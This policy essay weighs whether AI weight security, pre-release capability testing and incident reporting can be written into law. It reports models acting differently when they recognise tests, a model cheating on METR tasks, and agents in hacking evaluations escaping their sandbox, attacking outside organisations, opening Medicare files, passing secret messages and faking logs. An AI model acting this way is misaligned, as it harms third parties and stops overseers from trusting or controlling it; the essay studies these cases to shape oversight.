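**Multi-factor login**, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, has the best evidence. Microsoft researchers reported in 2023 that it cut the risk of an account being compromised by about 99%, and by almost as much when the password had already leaked. Protection against targeted attacks depends on the type of second proof. Google reported in 2019 that text-message codes blocked 76% of targeted attacks on its users and phone prompts blocked 90%, while nobody who used only a physical security key fell for targeted phishing. These were not randomised trials, and ordinary email users face weaker attackers than an AI company does. Still, a rule could safely name the method, as long as it allowed any equally phishing-resistant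 alternative. An auditor could check every account that can reach the weights, rather than a sample.

Past attacks show the need for another basic measure, prompt software updates. The criminals behind the SamSam ransomware reportedly earned $5.9 million by 2018 using flaws identified between 2010 and 2012. The attackers who breached LastPass, a password manager, began with an employee's home computer, exploiting a software flaw that the vendor had fixed more than two years earlier. RAND also cites automated scans in early 2024 that found known security problems on about 40% of websites. Updates cannot stop an attacker who uses a flaw nobody else has found, which is one reason the higher security levels need so many layers of defense.

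**Central storage** is easy to support, but it is hard to set a numeric limit on copies. OpenAI said in 2023 that it did not distribute the weights of its proprietary models beyond itself and Microsoft, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. A limit on who holds the weights is therefore practical, but a company that serves millions of customers needs copies in many data centres. A cap of, say, ten copies would penalise companies with many customers without making each copy safer. A rule could instead require a complete register of copies, with a named person approving each new location. An auditor could verify every entry in the register but couldn't prove that nobody had made an unlisted copy.

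**Limits on insiders** are disputed. Some experts told RAND that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary or infeasible. Two-person approval may make the dispute less important. Suppose each person with access has a 1 in 10,000 chance of becoming a thief in a given year. If 1,000 people can each copy the weights alone, the chance of at least one thief is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. Cutting the group to 30 reduces it to 0.3%. If the company keeps all 1,000 people but requires two to approve any copy, a theft needs at least two thieves, and the chance of that is about 0.5%.

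The real risk would be even lower if the two thieves never found each other. It would be higher if one hacker could take over two accounts, or if one employee approved whatever a colleague asked. A law can require two-person approval, enforced by software and recorded in logs, before anyone settles the right headcount. Vetting is harder to write into law because two auditors could easily disagree about whether a background check was deep enough.

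Experts can agree on a measure before there is enough evidence for it, as they did with **encryption during use**. Companies routinely encrypt stored data and data in transit, but a chip normally has to decrypt data to calculate with it. Confidential computing confines the decrypted data to a protected part of the hardware and lets an outsider verify what software is running there. RAND's experts overwhelmingly backed it as the next step, although it was not ready for production in mid-2024. In 2026, Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, the protection of memory depends partly on a separate processor, and the vendors' security claims exclude physical attacks. Current systems also don't prevent someone from combining several permitted operations to leak data. A rule requiring confidential computing today would in practice require whatever vendors happened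 to sell, and could lead people to overestimate how much it protects.

**Limits on outgoing data** work because model weights are large files. Sending out two terabytes would take about 27 minutes over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection, but 23 days at one megabyte per second. An auditor can measure the limit, and it works even against a thief nobody has detected, which few other measures do.

Such a cap is harder to use for a public service. At about four bytes per token, a company that sent customers a trillion tokens a day would send out four terabytes, twice the size of this model. A cap on the whole service low enough to stop a theft would also stop the business. The company could split the service into 100 clusters with separate caps of 40 gigabytes a day, so that a thief who controlled one of them would need 50 days. But each cluster would hold its own copy of the weights, which conflicts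 with the aim of having few copies. Some of RAND's experts called such limits extremely useful and easy to live with, while others thought them ineffective and very costly. Differences between products may explain part of this disagreement. Thiergart and colleagues state that their cap works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs that need to leave. If developers learn to fit the same abilities into a model a tenth of the size, a theft that would have taken 23 days would take about two.

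**Penetration testing** would be easy to require by law, but surviving a test shouldn't be the standard for compliance, because a failed attack is weak evidence of security in any adversarial test. At level 3, RAND's version includes an elite outside team with substantial funding, access to designs and code, and a brief that covers insider threats. A rule could require those conditions.

### A list of controls or a programme

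California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models lists security measures but lets companies substitute others that meet the same objectives. Rules could take many other forms between a fixed list and an open-ended duty.

With a fixed list of security controls, a company knows what to buy and an auditor knows what to look for. The list applies whether or not the company thinks its model is dangerous, and a regulator can prove a violation from account settings or a missing log. But a thief can read the list too, and will look for whatever it leaves out. A company can also spend its security budget on the listed controls when its weak point is a careless contractor. RAND says its own benchmarks are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, so a legislature that copied them into a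 statute would be using them for a purpose RAND did not intend.

Anthropic's 2026 framework proposes a flexible standard instead of a fixed list of controls. It would require a security programme that covers the whole development environment, protects against outsiders and insiders, and is "scaled to the consequences of compromise". Developers could update the programme as attackers change their methods, and the developer of a harmless model would not have to protect it as heavily as a dangerous one. The standard would also cover cases a list might miss, such as outside evaluators who hold versions of a model with its safeguards removed.

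The word "scaled" lets each company judge how much harm a theft would do. Two companies with similar models could reach different answers: one decides that a theft would be embarrassing and defends against criminals, while the other decides that it would endanger the country and defends against spies. Both can claim to comply. A regulator who thinks the first company is wrong has to show what its model could do in the wrong hands, which depends on capability tests that have their own problems of method. RAND noticed the same weakness in general-purpose frameworks that let each organisation set its own requirements, which can lead to "wildly different conceptions" of what good security needs.

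Anthropic's proposal contains some fixed duties. A developer would have to describe its programme publicly in general terms, give the agency details on request, and run regular penetration tests that include insider threats. It would also have to tell the agency the categories of problem the testers found and its progress in fixing them. An auditor could check most of this. But the proposal sets no minimum level of protection, so a company could comply with all these duties while letting staff log in to the weights with only a password.

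The better design requires a short list of controls as a minimum and a scaled security programme beyond it. The list should include only controls that make sense for any model worth stealing, and the law should state that meeting it is not enough. An agency, not the legislature, should maintain the list.

### Attackers backed by states

No list of security measures is known to stop the most capable states. RAND's experts largely agreed about levels 1 and 2 but disagreed more at each higher level. At the highest level, opinions ranged from the view that level 3 is enough against everyone to the view that no system would be a serious obstacle to a top-priority state operation. A legislature can't base a pass mark on opinions that far apart.

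RAND also concluded that off-the-shelf products and standard practice could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. A rule that required this level of defense would leave every online service in violation. Thiergart and colleagues avoid the problem by disconnecting the network, which suits their main case, a company that uses its best model internally to automate AI research, but not a model that the company wants to sell online.

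Some of the missing protection can only come from governments. Private employers cannot investigate their staff as thoroughly as a security-clearance agency can, and Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting could ever be enough. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach that level. A law that put the whole burden on developers would fail where they most need the state's help.

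Certifying more security than a company has is also dangerous. A company officially certified as able to resist foreign intelligence services might train a model that it would otherwise have judged too dangerous to keep. This false assurance would be especially harmful because the mistake would become visible only after a theft, if ever.

Waiting also has drawbacks, since secure buildings and new chips take years. A legislature could start by requiring developers above a high spending threshold to submit a plan, with target dates, for reaching level 5. The plan would include what they have ordered from chip vendors, which sites they could convert and what they need from the government. An auditor can check orders and building plans. Planning costs far less than rebuilding, and it would give lawmakers a realistic idea of the price before they decided whether to require developers to carry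 out the plans.

### Developers who publish their weights

RAND excludes open models from its analysis because guarding particular copies is pointless once anyone can download the model. A weight-security rule should therefore apply only to unreleased weights. Otherwise, it would unintentionally ban publishing weights, as a general shutdown duty would.

The exemption should start when a company publishes a model's weights, not when it announces plans to. Before publication, the company can still change its mind, perhaps because a test reveals a dangerous capability, but a leak would remove that option. The exemption should also apply to each model separately, so that a company that gives away a small model still has to protect the large one it keeps. Developers can cryptographically sign published files so that users can detect tampered copies, and requiring this would add very little burden.

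A company that finds security too expensive could avoid the rule by publishing its model, which is the outcome the rule was meant to prevent. Rewording the security rule can't fix this. Lawmakers have to decide separately whether some models are too dangerous to publish. If they decide that none are, the security rule will protect only the models that their owners choose not to publish.

### Which parts pass

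Phishing-resistant login passes at all four layers. The law can require it, apply the requirement to every person or automated system able to reach the weights, specify which methods count, and set the acceptable number of exceptions at zero. Two-person approval for copying weights, with logs that the people involved cannot alter, passes at the first three layers. Its pass mark is less clear, because people can give approval carelessly even when it is properly recorded.

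A register of copies of the weights passes on the existence and coverage layers, but a maximum number of copies does not. Penetration testing also passes on both layers, and the law can set how much time testers get and what they may see.

Limits on outgoing data are close to ready to be a fixed rule for models that a company uses only internally. The law could require a hardware cap without naming a figure, and make the company justify the cap's size to the regulator. For models sold to the public, a principle is better than a fixed rule until the technology settles. The same is true of encryption during use, for all models. A fixed rule should also leave out depth of vetting, total headcount and any claim to stop a determined state for now.

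## Can a duty to test models before release be fixed in rules?

A duty to test frontier models for dangerous capabilities is easy to write, and 50 of the 51 experts in the 2023 survey supported such tests. A law that also specified how to test, or which result should stop a release, would rely on methods that testers are still developing. The table applies the five criteria to each layer of the duty.

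| Layer | Expert agreement | Evidence | Cost if the rule is wrong | Checkability | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A test takes place | Very strong | Indirect, but enough for a light duty | Small, if testers contain the model | High: dated records | High, if the duty does not wait for release |
| Dangers covered | Strong for a few severe dangers, weaker for social harms | Moderate, and mostly about the dangers | Moderate | High, if the list is narrow | Fairly high, if an agency keeps the list |
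| Method | Weak | Good at finding dangers, poor at ruling them out | Large, if it locks in a weak test | High for the conditions, low for the quality | Low |
| Result that blocks release | Weak | Very little | Large, whether the rule blocks too much or too little | High for a score, low for a judgement | Low |

A test prevents harm only if it detects the danger and somebody then acts on the result. If tests detect 60% of dangerous models and people act on half of those results, testing prevents 30% of the harm. Perfect tests would raise that to 50%, and raising it further would require people to act on more of the results.

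### Making sure somebody tests

The FRONTIER Act might not require smaller frontier developers to test their models. Under the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives, every frontier developer must publish a report before or when it deploys a new model, covering each assessment of catastrophic risk it made under its safety framework. But only "large" developers need a framework, so on one reading, a smaller developer with a model above 10²⁶ operations could comply by publishing a report that lists no assessments. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, describes the duties of this lowest tier as basic transparency. Large developers come closer to having a duty to test, because they must follow a framework that explains how they assess each model, though they write that framework themselves.

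Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes requiring the largest developers to test their models and publish a summary of the results. An inspector could check compliance from a dated record, and one sentence in the rules would be enough to extend the duty to every developer above the computing threshold.

Government officials could also do the testing. The US Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), which Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced, would give the Department of Energy 90 days to set up a testing programme. Any developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to take part and, on request, hand over its code, training data and weights, or face a fine of at least $1 million a day. This avoids relying on companies to judge their own models, but the bill does not define taking part or set a time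 limit for the department's tests, so a developer could not be sure when it had done enough to release its model.

### Which dangers?

The proposals disagree about what to test for. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), covers only "advanced cyber capabilities". The FRONTIER Act's list is nearly the same as Illinois's. Anthropic names biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and the automation of AI research, which it expects to make the other three worse.

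The Senate bill has the broadest list, which includes deception by AI systems, threats to critical infrastructure, and "significant erosion" of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labour markets. Nobody has a pre-release test that can predict a model's effect on the labour market. The bill also defines loss of control to include any system that behaves contrary to its instructions. A chatbot that writes four paragraphs when a user asked for two would meet that definition, so every model would show a high rate of "adverse incidents" and the figure would mean little.

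A statute can safely name a few severe dangers and let an agency add to them. The FRONTIER Act also leaves an agency to decide when a developer must report again on a model it has changed. The bill's examples of a "substantial modification" include releasing a model's weights and letting customers fine-tune it. Its definition is circular, because a change counts if it makes a new risk assessment necessary. The responsible official would have 180 days to write usable criteria. This division of labour is sensible as long as the official writes them.

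### Release is a poor trigger

Most of these duties depend on when a model leaves the company. The Senate bill bars a developer that is not taking part from providing a model "outside the custody of the developer". The FRONTIER Act defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, unless it is shared mainly for development or evaluation.

But a developer can use a new model for months before releasing it, to write its software, run its experiments and search for security flaws. The model in the Hugging Face breach was unreleased. Automated AI research, the fourth danger on Anthropic's list, would take place almost entirely inside the company developing the model.

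The FRONTIER Act partly covers the risks of using models internally. A large developer's framework must cover the decision to use a model internally, and the developer must send the government a summary of the risks from internal use every three months, unless the two agree on another schedule. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan's rewrite would add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Companies in the lowest tier would still have to file a report only at deployment.

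A better trigger is the moment a developer first gives a model access to anything outside the test environment, such as the company's code, staff accounts or the internet. Access logs would show the date. Developers save many intermediate versions during training, so the rule would have to say which ones count. It could cover the first version to get such access and any later version that is materially more capable.

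Release should remain a trigger for testing, in addition to internal use. It exposes the model to outsiders who want to misuse it, and publishing the weights makes that exposure permanent. Tests before internal use would have to cover what the model might do on its own, and tests before release would also have to cover what outsiders could do with it.

### Why the method is the weak layer

Suppose a model succeeds at a difficult hacking task in 5% of attempts. A tester who tries once will probably report that it cannot do the task, while a tester who tries 50 times has a 92% chance of seeing it succeed at least once. Testers make many other choices that can each change the result, including which tools the model gets, how long it may work, whether to train it further on similar tasks, and whether to turn off its safeguards.

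A developer that wants to release its model gains from testing that makes little effort to draw out dangerous capabilities, and an outsider can rarely prove that more effort would have found more. A rule could fix the number of attempts testers must make, but the right number depends on how many an attacker can afford, which rises as computing gets cheaper. A rule could much more easily require the test report to state the number of attempts, the tools used, the hours testers spent and the safeguards they removed. Two auditors would agree on whether a report contained those facts, and readers could at least see when a test was weak.

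#### Models that recognise a test

A model can behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, reported how often models mentioned in their written reasoning that they might be in an evaluation. The rate rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run. The researchers also found evidence that models acted covertly less often when they recognised a test, so a clean result may be partly due to the model recognising the test.

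A model might misbehave at a rate *m* when it thinks a situation is real and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises a share *a* of tests, testers will observe a rate of *m*(1 − *a*). With *m* at 5% and *a* at 20.6%, they would see about 4%, which is fairly close to the true rate. If the model recognised 95% of tests, they would see 0.25%, a twentieth of the true rate. Testers also cannot measure *a* directly. They can count how often a model writes that it may be in a test, but newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

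A legislature could require tests to be realistic, but that is a principle rather than a fixed rule, and whether a test is realistic depends on the model being tested. A newer model might detect that a scenario is a test even if an older one did not.

#### One model, three measurements

Testers also have to decide what counts as success. When METR measured the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model sometimes cheated by getting the required result without doing the task as intended. METR estimated the horizon at 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. A third way of handling the cheating gave 71 hours. The highest estimate is at least about 24 times the lowest, which equals about a year and a half of progress if the horizon doubles every four months.

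Suppose a law required extra protections for any model with a time horizon above 40 hours. Whether it covered Sol would depend entirely on how cheating was scored. An employer would count cheating as failure because the model did not do the work. But an official worried about cyberattacks might see a model that found an unexpected way around the rules as more dangerous. A protocol can specify how to score cheating, but only after lawmakers have decided which danger they are measuring.

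#### Tests with mistakes in them

In July 2026, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of a widely used coding test was broken. If correct answers to the broken questions are marked wrong, a perfect model would score about 70%, and a rule that applied above 75% would never apply to any model. If wrong answers are marked correct, weak models would score too high. Researchers can correct a voluntary benchmark in a few weeks, but if a statute named the test, companies would have to keep using it until the legislature changed the law. Even a test without mistakes stops being useful once models get nearly full marks.

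The federal order keeps its benchmark classified to avoid some of these problems, since developers cannot easily train their models on questions they have not seen. However, the secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding errors in the test, and the order requires officials to share their assessments only "as appropriate". Companies could not challenge the test the way cement manufacturers challenged the EPA's data. Such a test could justify inviting a company to talk to the government, but it would be a poor basis for ordering one to withdraw a product.

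### When the test does the harm

In 2026, some tests for dangerous capabilities caused the kind of harm they were meant to detect. In July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations, in incidents going back to April, during evaluations that staff had set up incorrectly. According to Anadolu Agency, one model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Meta and Google have also disclosed that models in misconfigured evaluations reached real organisations.

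A testing mandate could make such accidents more common, because it would require more companies to run more of these tests, and good elicitation means pushing a model hard with its safeguards off. Suppose one test in 1,000 lets a model reach a real system. If a mandate led to 500 tests a year, the chance of at least one such accident each year would be 39%. Better containment that cut the rate to one in 10,000 would reduce that chance to about 5%.

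The federal proposals include little about containing tests. The executive order calls for protecting a developer's secrets when the government gets access to a model. The Senate bill would have the Department of Energy recommend containment protocols for risks that its tests identify, but sets no rules for the tests themselves. The section-by-section summary of the FRONTIER Act from Rep. Trahan's office includes no duty to contain tests.

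A mandate should include four conditions, which would also bind outside evaluators:

- The model has no route to any system whose owner has not agreed to take part.
- Before the test starts, staff try to reach an outside address from inside the environment, and record that they failed.
- The environment logs every attempted connection, and a named person can stop the test.
- If a model does get out, the developer tells the affected organisation promptly.

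These conditions do well on the five criteria. They add little cost, an auditor can repeat the connection check in minutes, and none of them depends on how a model works. They would probably also have caught simple configuration mistakes, though not a model that found an unknown flaw in the environment.

Containment makes tests less realistic. A model that cannot reach the internet may detect that it is being tested, and testers cannot see what it would do with live information. Testers can build copies of websites and company networks, but good copies are expensive, and the model may still detect the test. For tests of cyberattack and autonomous behaviour, lawmakers should accept this loss of realism, because running a realistic test on someone else's network means attacking it.

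### What result should stop a release?

The Trump administration improvised an answer to this question in June 2026. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive had reportedly told the Treasury Secretary about a jailbreak in Anthropic's Fable 5 model. Anthropic refused to withdraw its models, arguing that a narrow jailbreak did not justify it. The Commerce Department then imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, requiring foreign nationals to get US approval to use them. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls this use of export-control law unprecedented. Anthropic could not block only foreign users, so it removed public access to both models worldwide.

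White House officials at first demanded a guarantee that nobody could get around the safeguards on any of Anthropic's frontier models. Security experts told reporters that this might be impossible. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic blocked the jailbreak. OpenAI meanwhile limited its GPT-5.6 models to vetted customers at the White House's request.

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that such steps amount to a de facto licensing system, although the June order stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing. Dean Ball, who wrote much of the administration's AI Action Plan and was about to join OpenAI, complained that the approval requirements "change constantly and are always a secret, even to the administration itself". Ball had an interest in criticising the requirements, but companies could not look up the standard they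 had to meet.

The table compares four proposals for testing and blocking models.

| Proposal | Who chooses the tests | What can stop a model | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order of June 2026 | Government, using a classified benchmark | Nothing in the order, since taking part is voluntary | Signed 2 June |
| FRONTIER Act | The developer, and for the largest companies a licensed verifier too | An emergency order from the Commerce Secretary | In committee; Trahan is rewriting it |
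| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Department of Energy | Failure to take part or hand over material | In committee |
| Anthropic's draft bill | The developer, with reviews by a registered evaluator | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Private draft |

Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, a developer that cooperated with testing would get a report on the risks and could then deploy the model, however bad the results. The bill's stated purpose is to give Congress data for a permanent system, and the department would have 360 days to recommend one. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. This is a defensible way to start because it collects evidence before anyone sets a pass mark.

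The executive order also sets no pass mark. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are powerful enough to be covered, and their developers may give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that a May draft allowed 90 days and that some industry officials wanted 14. A time limit is easy to write and check, but the range from 14 to 90 days suggests that nobody knows how long a good test takes.

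#### Emergency powers

The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use if it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order could take effect immediately and would last at most 45 days. The company would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too urgent. A final order would need a written finding and would expire after 90 days unless renewed on a new finding. If the company asked for a hearing, the Secretary would have to justify the order, and the company could then go to court. The bill would make this the only way for federal officials to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could presumably still cite some other ground, as they did in June.

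Under Anthropic's draft bill, the government would need a court order before it could halt a model. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that only the Commerce Department could seek the order, from a federal judge in Washington. The judge could grant it only if there was a foreseeable, near-term risk of harm on the scale that Illinois calls catastrophic, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this design, having lost two models to an executive decision a few months earlier. The draft would still subject the company to a power that no federal statute now spells out.

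The choice between them depends on what happens during the delay. If a company sells access to a model that runs on its own servers, a judge can stop it a few days later and end most of the danger. If a company publishes the weights, a later order achieves almost nothing. The government would need to know about such a release in advance, but the FRONTIER Act lets a developer publish its report on the day of deployment. Requiring a short notice period before weights are published would strengthen the blocking power more than lowering the legal threshold would.

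Neither emergency power sets a pass mark for tests. A test can show that a model can help someone make a pathogen, but whether a catastrophe is imminent also depends on who can use the model and what other protections exist. For everyday decisions, the FRONTIER Act uses a looser standard: precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This could allow a model with expected benefits of $50 billion to carry a 1% chance of a $1 trillion disaster, since the expected loss is $10 billion. The developer and its customers might receive most of the benefits, while most of the loss falls on everyone else. Licensed verifiers would have to make this judgement, and two of them could easily disagree.

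### Bills that expire in January

Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill will have to reintroduce them in January unless Congress passes them first. The FRONTIER Act had 11 bipartisan co-sponsors in November, according to Crowell & Moring. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill had not moved since it was referred to committee in September 2025, according to a June copy of Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*.

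Senator Mark Warner has outlined a process, led by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, to test and verify models. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* cites a Politico report that a draft from Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz would make companies legally responsible for mitigating their models' harms.

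### A detailed protocol, or only the duty?

The best argument for fixing a detailed protocol now is that if companies choose their own methods, the least careful company will tend to get the cleanest results, and nobody can compare its model with a rival's. Even a mediocre test, if everyone takes it in the same way, shows which model scored higher and whether scores are rising. A published protocol would also have been fairer to Anthropic than a demand that officials made up during a crisis. The company had asked for a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Supporters can add that a protocol need only set a minimum, such as 50 attempts, and leave testers free to make 500.

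The case for fixing only the duty to test is that a testing protocol written into law could mislead people. Developers would train their models to pass it, and an official pass could create more false assurance than a company's own claims. Kaplow's argument that rules suit frequent conduct also counts against a fixed protocol, because developers release few models.

Fathom, a group that supports the FRONTIER Act, praises it for not writing a single testing method into law. The bill would license competing verifiers, each with its own benchmarks and a plan to keep them current. A verifier could lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected. This encourages better methods, but developers would choose among the verifiers, and the bill would shield verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. The threat of losing the licence would therefore be nearly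 the only thing keeping verifiers strict, and the regulator would need enough expertise to know when to revoke it.

The case for fixing only the duty to test is stronger than the case for fixing the method too, but it does not justify leaving the method entirely to companies. An agency could publish a common test each year and require every covered developer to run it alongside the developer's own strongest tests, with no pass mark. Officials could compare developers' scores, and companies would have less reason to train their models for the test because a low score could not block a release. The agency could replace the test when it no longer suited newer models. If a common test predicted real problems for several years, lawmakers would have some evidence for attaching consequences to its results.

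The statute itself can require testing for a short list of dangers before a model leaves the test environment and again before release. It can also set the containment conditions and require a full account of how the testers tried to elicit each capability. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* quotes Daniel Ho of Stanford, who warned that testing before deployment "is important, but it is not enough". Even good testers will miss some dangers, so the law also needs to provide a way to find them after the model is in use.

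## Is serious-incident reporting ready to be a fixed rule?

Experts support serious-incident reporting more than any other safeguard. Of the four candidates, it is the only one that Schuett and colleagues placed near the rule end of their scale. But when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the only American frontier AI law then in force probably did not require OpenAI to report the break-in.

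A reporting duty has six parts: a definition of the events that count, a trigger that starts the clock, a deadline, a recipient, the content of the report, and rules on who else may see it. Lawmakers can settle most of these with a number, a name or a short list. The definition is much harder to settle, and the existing laws fall short on it.

### Four versions of the duty

The table compares the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), New York's RAISE Act, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* (part of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI), and the framework Anthropic proposed in June 2026. The description of the RAISE Act comes from IRMI, a publisher for the insurance industry.

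| Text | Events that count | What starts the clock | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Weight theft or loss of control that kills or injures; catastrophic harm; a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk | Discovering the incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services, or another suitable authority for the 24-hour notice |
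| New York, RAISE Act | Same as California | Determining that an incident has occurred, or learning facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours, or 24 hours as in California | A new state office, or another suitable authority for the 24-hour notice |
| EU code of practice | Disruption of critical infrastructure; a serious cybersecurity breach, including weight theft; death; serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | Becoming aware of the model's involvement | 2, 5, 10 and 15 days respectively | The EU's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
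| Anthropic's framework | Same as California, except that weight theft counts without any injury | Discovering the incident, or facts that support a reasonable belief | 15 days | A federal agency |

Under California's law, a company whose best model is stolen by a foreign intelligence service does not have to report the theft unless somebody is hurt. The same law's chapter on whistleblowers, reproduced by FindLaw, also counts weight theft that damages property, so the law defines the same kind of incident in two ways. The EU code covers theft without injury but is voluntary. The AI Act requires reports of serious incidents "without undue delay", but its list of such incidents does not include cybersecurity breaches.

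The trigger for the reporting deadline matters because a company may suspect an incident for weeks before it is sure. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that New York's governor had proposed California's 15-day deadline and its requirement that an incident had definitely occurred. Legislators got her to accept a 72-hour deadline that starts when a company reasonably believes an incident has occurred, so a company cannot postpone it by leaving its investigation unfinished.

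California and New York ask only for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the company was using the model internally. The EU code asks for much more. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that assesses AI companies' safety practices, it asks for the chain of events, the harm, the people affected, the corrective actions and an analysis of the root cause. Under the code, companies must update their report every four weeks until the incident is resolved, then file a final one within 60 days.

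Both states exempt the reports from public-records law. California's emergency office must send legislators an anonymised summary each year from 1 January 2027, and New York's new office must do so from 2028.

### The Hugging Face attack

During an OpenAI hacking test in July, AI agents used a previously unknown flaw in a service that fetches software packages to reach the internet. They attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July and also compromised a customer of another company, Modal Labs, according to a Reuters report in the AI Incident Database. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion on its own and disclosed it on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI traced the intrusion to its test, and it said so publicly the next day.

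Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, tested the attack against the incident definition that California, New York and Illinois share. Nobody was hurt, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the clause on deception could apply. That clause applies only when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

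Arnold and Llerena thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, or might just have used every available means to finish the task. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes the law as excluding the kind of test OpenAI was running. But the law excludes only tests designed to find out whether models would deceive their developer, and OpenAI designed this one to measure hacking. Arnold and Llerena considered the increase in catastrophic risk the hardest condition to meet.

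On 10 August, a deputy director of California's emergency office told a legislative hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to the local news site Mission Local. About two weeks later, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. This evidence makes it much easier to argue that the agents were deceptive, but a 15-day deadline counted from 20 July would have expired on 4 August, three weeks before the evidence was public. As Arnold and Llerena complain, to file a report a company must already know what the report is supposed to help establish.

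Anthropic's framework has the same deception clause, so the attack might have gone unreported under that too. The EU code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches fits the attack much better, because nobody has to decide what the agents intended. California's vetoed SB 1047 also had a broader definition. Under the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, a model acting autonomously without a user's request could count as an incident even if it caused no harm, but only if the incident "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm". State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, believes it would have covered the attack, though the company might still have disputed whether the attack met that condition.

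### The Australian Medicare files

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September.

On those facts, the incident would almost certainly not count under the state laws or Anthropic's framework, because no one was physically injured and getting into someone else's files is not the same as deceiving the developer. Under the EU code, the answer depends on whether the breach was "serious" and whether the AI Act covers an intrusion in Australia, which is doubtful.

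The table shows when OpenAI would have had to report each event if it counted. The Medicare dates are ranges because OpenAI might have learned of the incident on any day from 1 to 31 August. New York's law was not yet in force.

| Text | Does the Hugging Face attack count? | Latest report | Does the Medicare incident count? | Latest report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Probably not | 4 August | Almost certainly not | 16 August to 15 September |
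| New York, RAISE Act | Probably not | 23 July | Almost certainly not | 4 August to 3 September |
| EU code of practice | Yes, if the AI Act applies | 25 July | Doubtful | 6 August to 5 September |
| Anthropic's framework | Probably not | 4 August | Almost certainly not | 16 August to 15 September |

OpenAI's public statement on the Hugging Face incident, made on 21 July, came before every deadline counted from the day OpenAI traced the attack. Its notice to Australia would have missed the New York and EU deadlines whichever day in August OpenAI learned of the incident it was reporting. The notice would have met a 15-day deadline only if that day was 26 August or later.

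All four reporting deadlines run from when the company knows or suspects something, so the weeks between June and August would not have counted. A company with poor monitoring therefore gets more time to report an incident. A report should at least state when the incident began and when the company found it, so that officials can see the delay.

Even a timely report might not have reached the people affected. Every recipient in the first table is a state, federal or European authority, so Australia would have depended on one of them to pass on the warning. Hugging Face would have too, if it had not caught the agents itself.

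### Was either event reported under a law?

OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities about the Hugging Face attack, but there is no public sign of a formal report under any AI law. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* relays a Euronews report that the European Commission found OpenAI's and Anthropic's voluntary accounts inadequate and demanded more information. According to Constantin's *AI must remain under human direction* (2026), the AI Office was investigating both companies by October.

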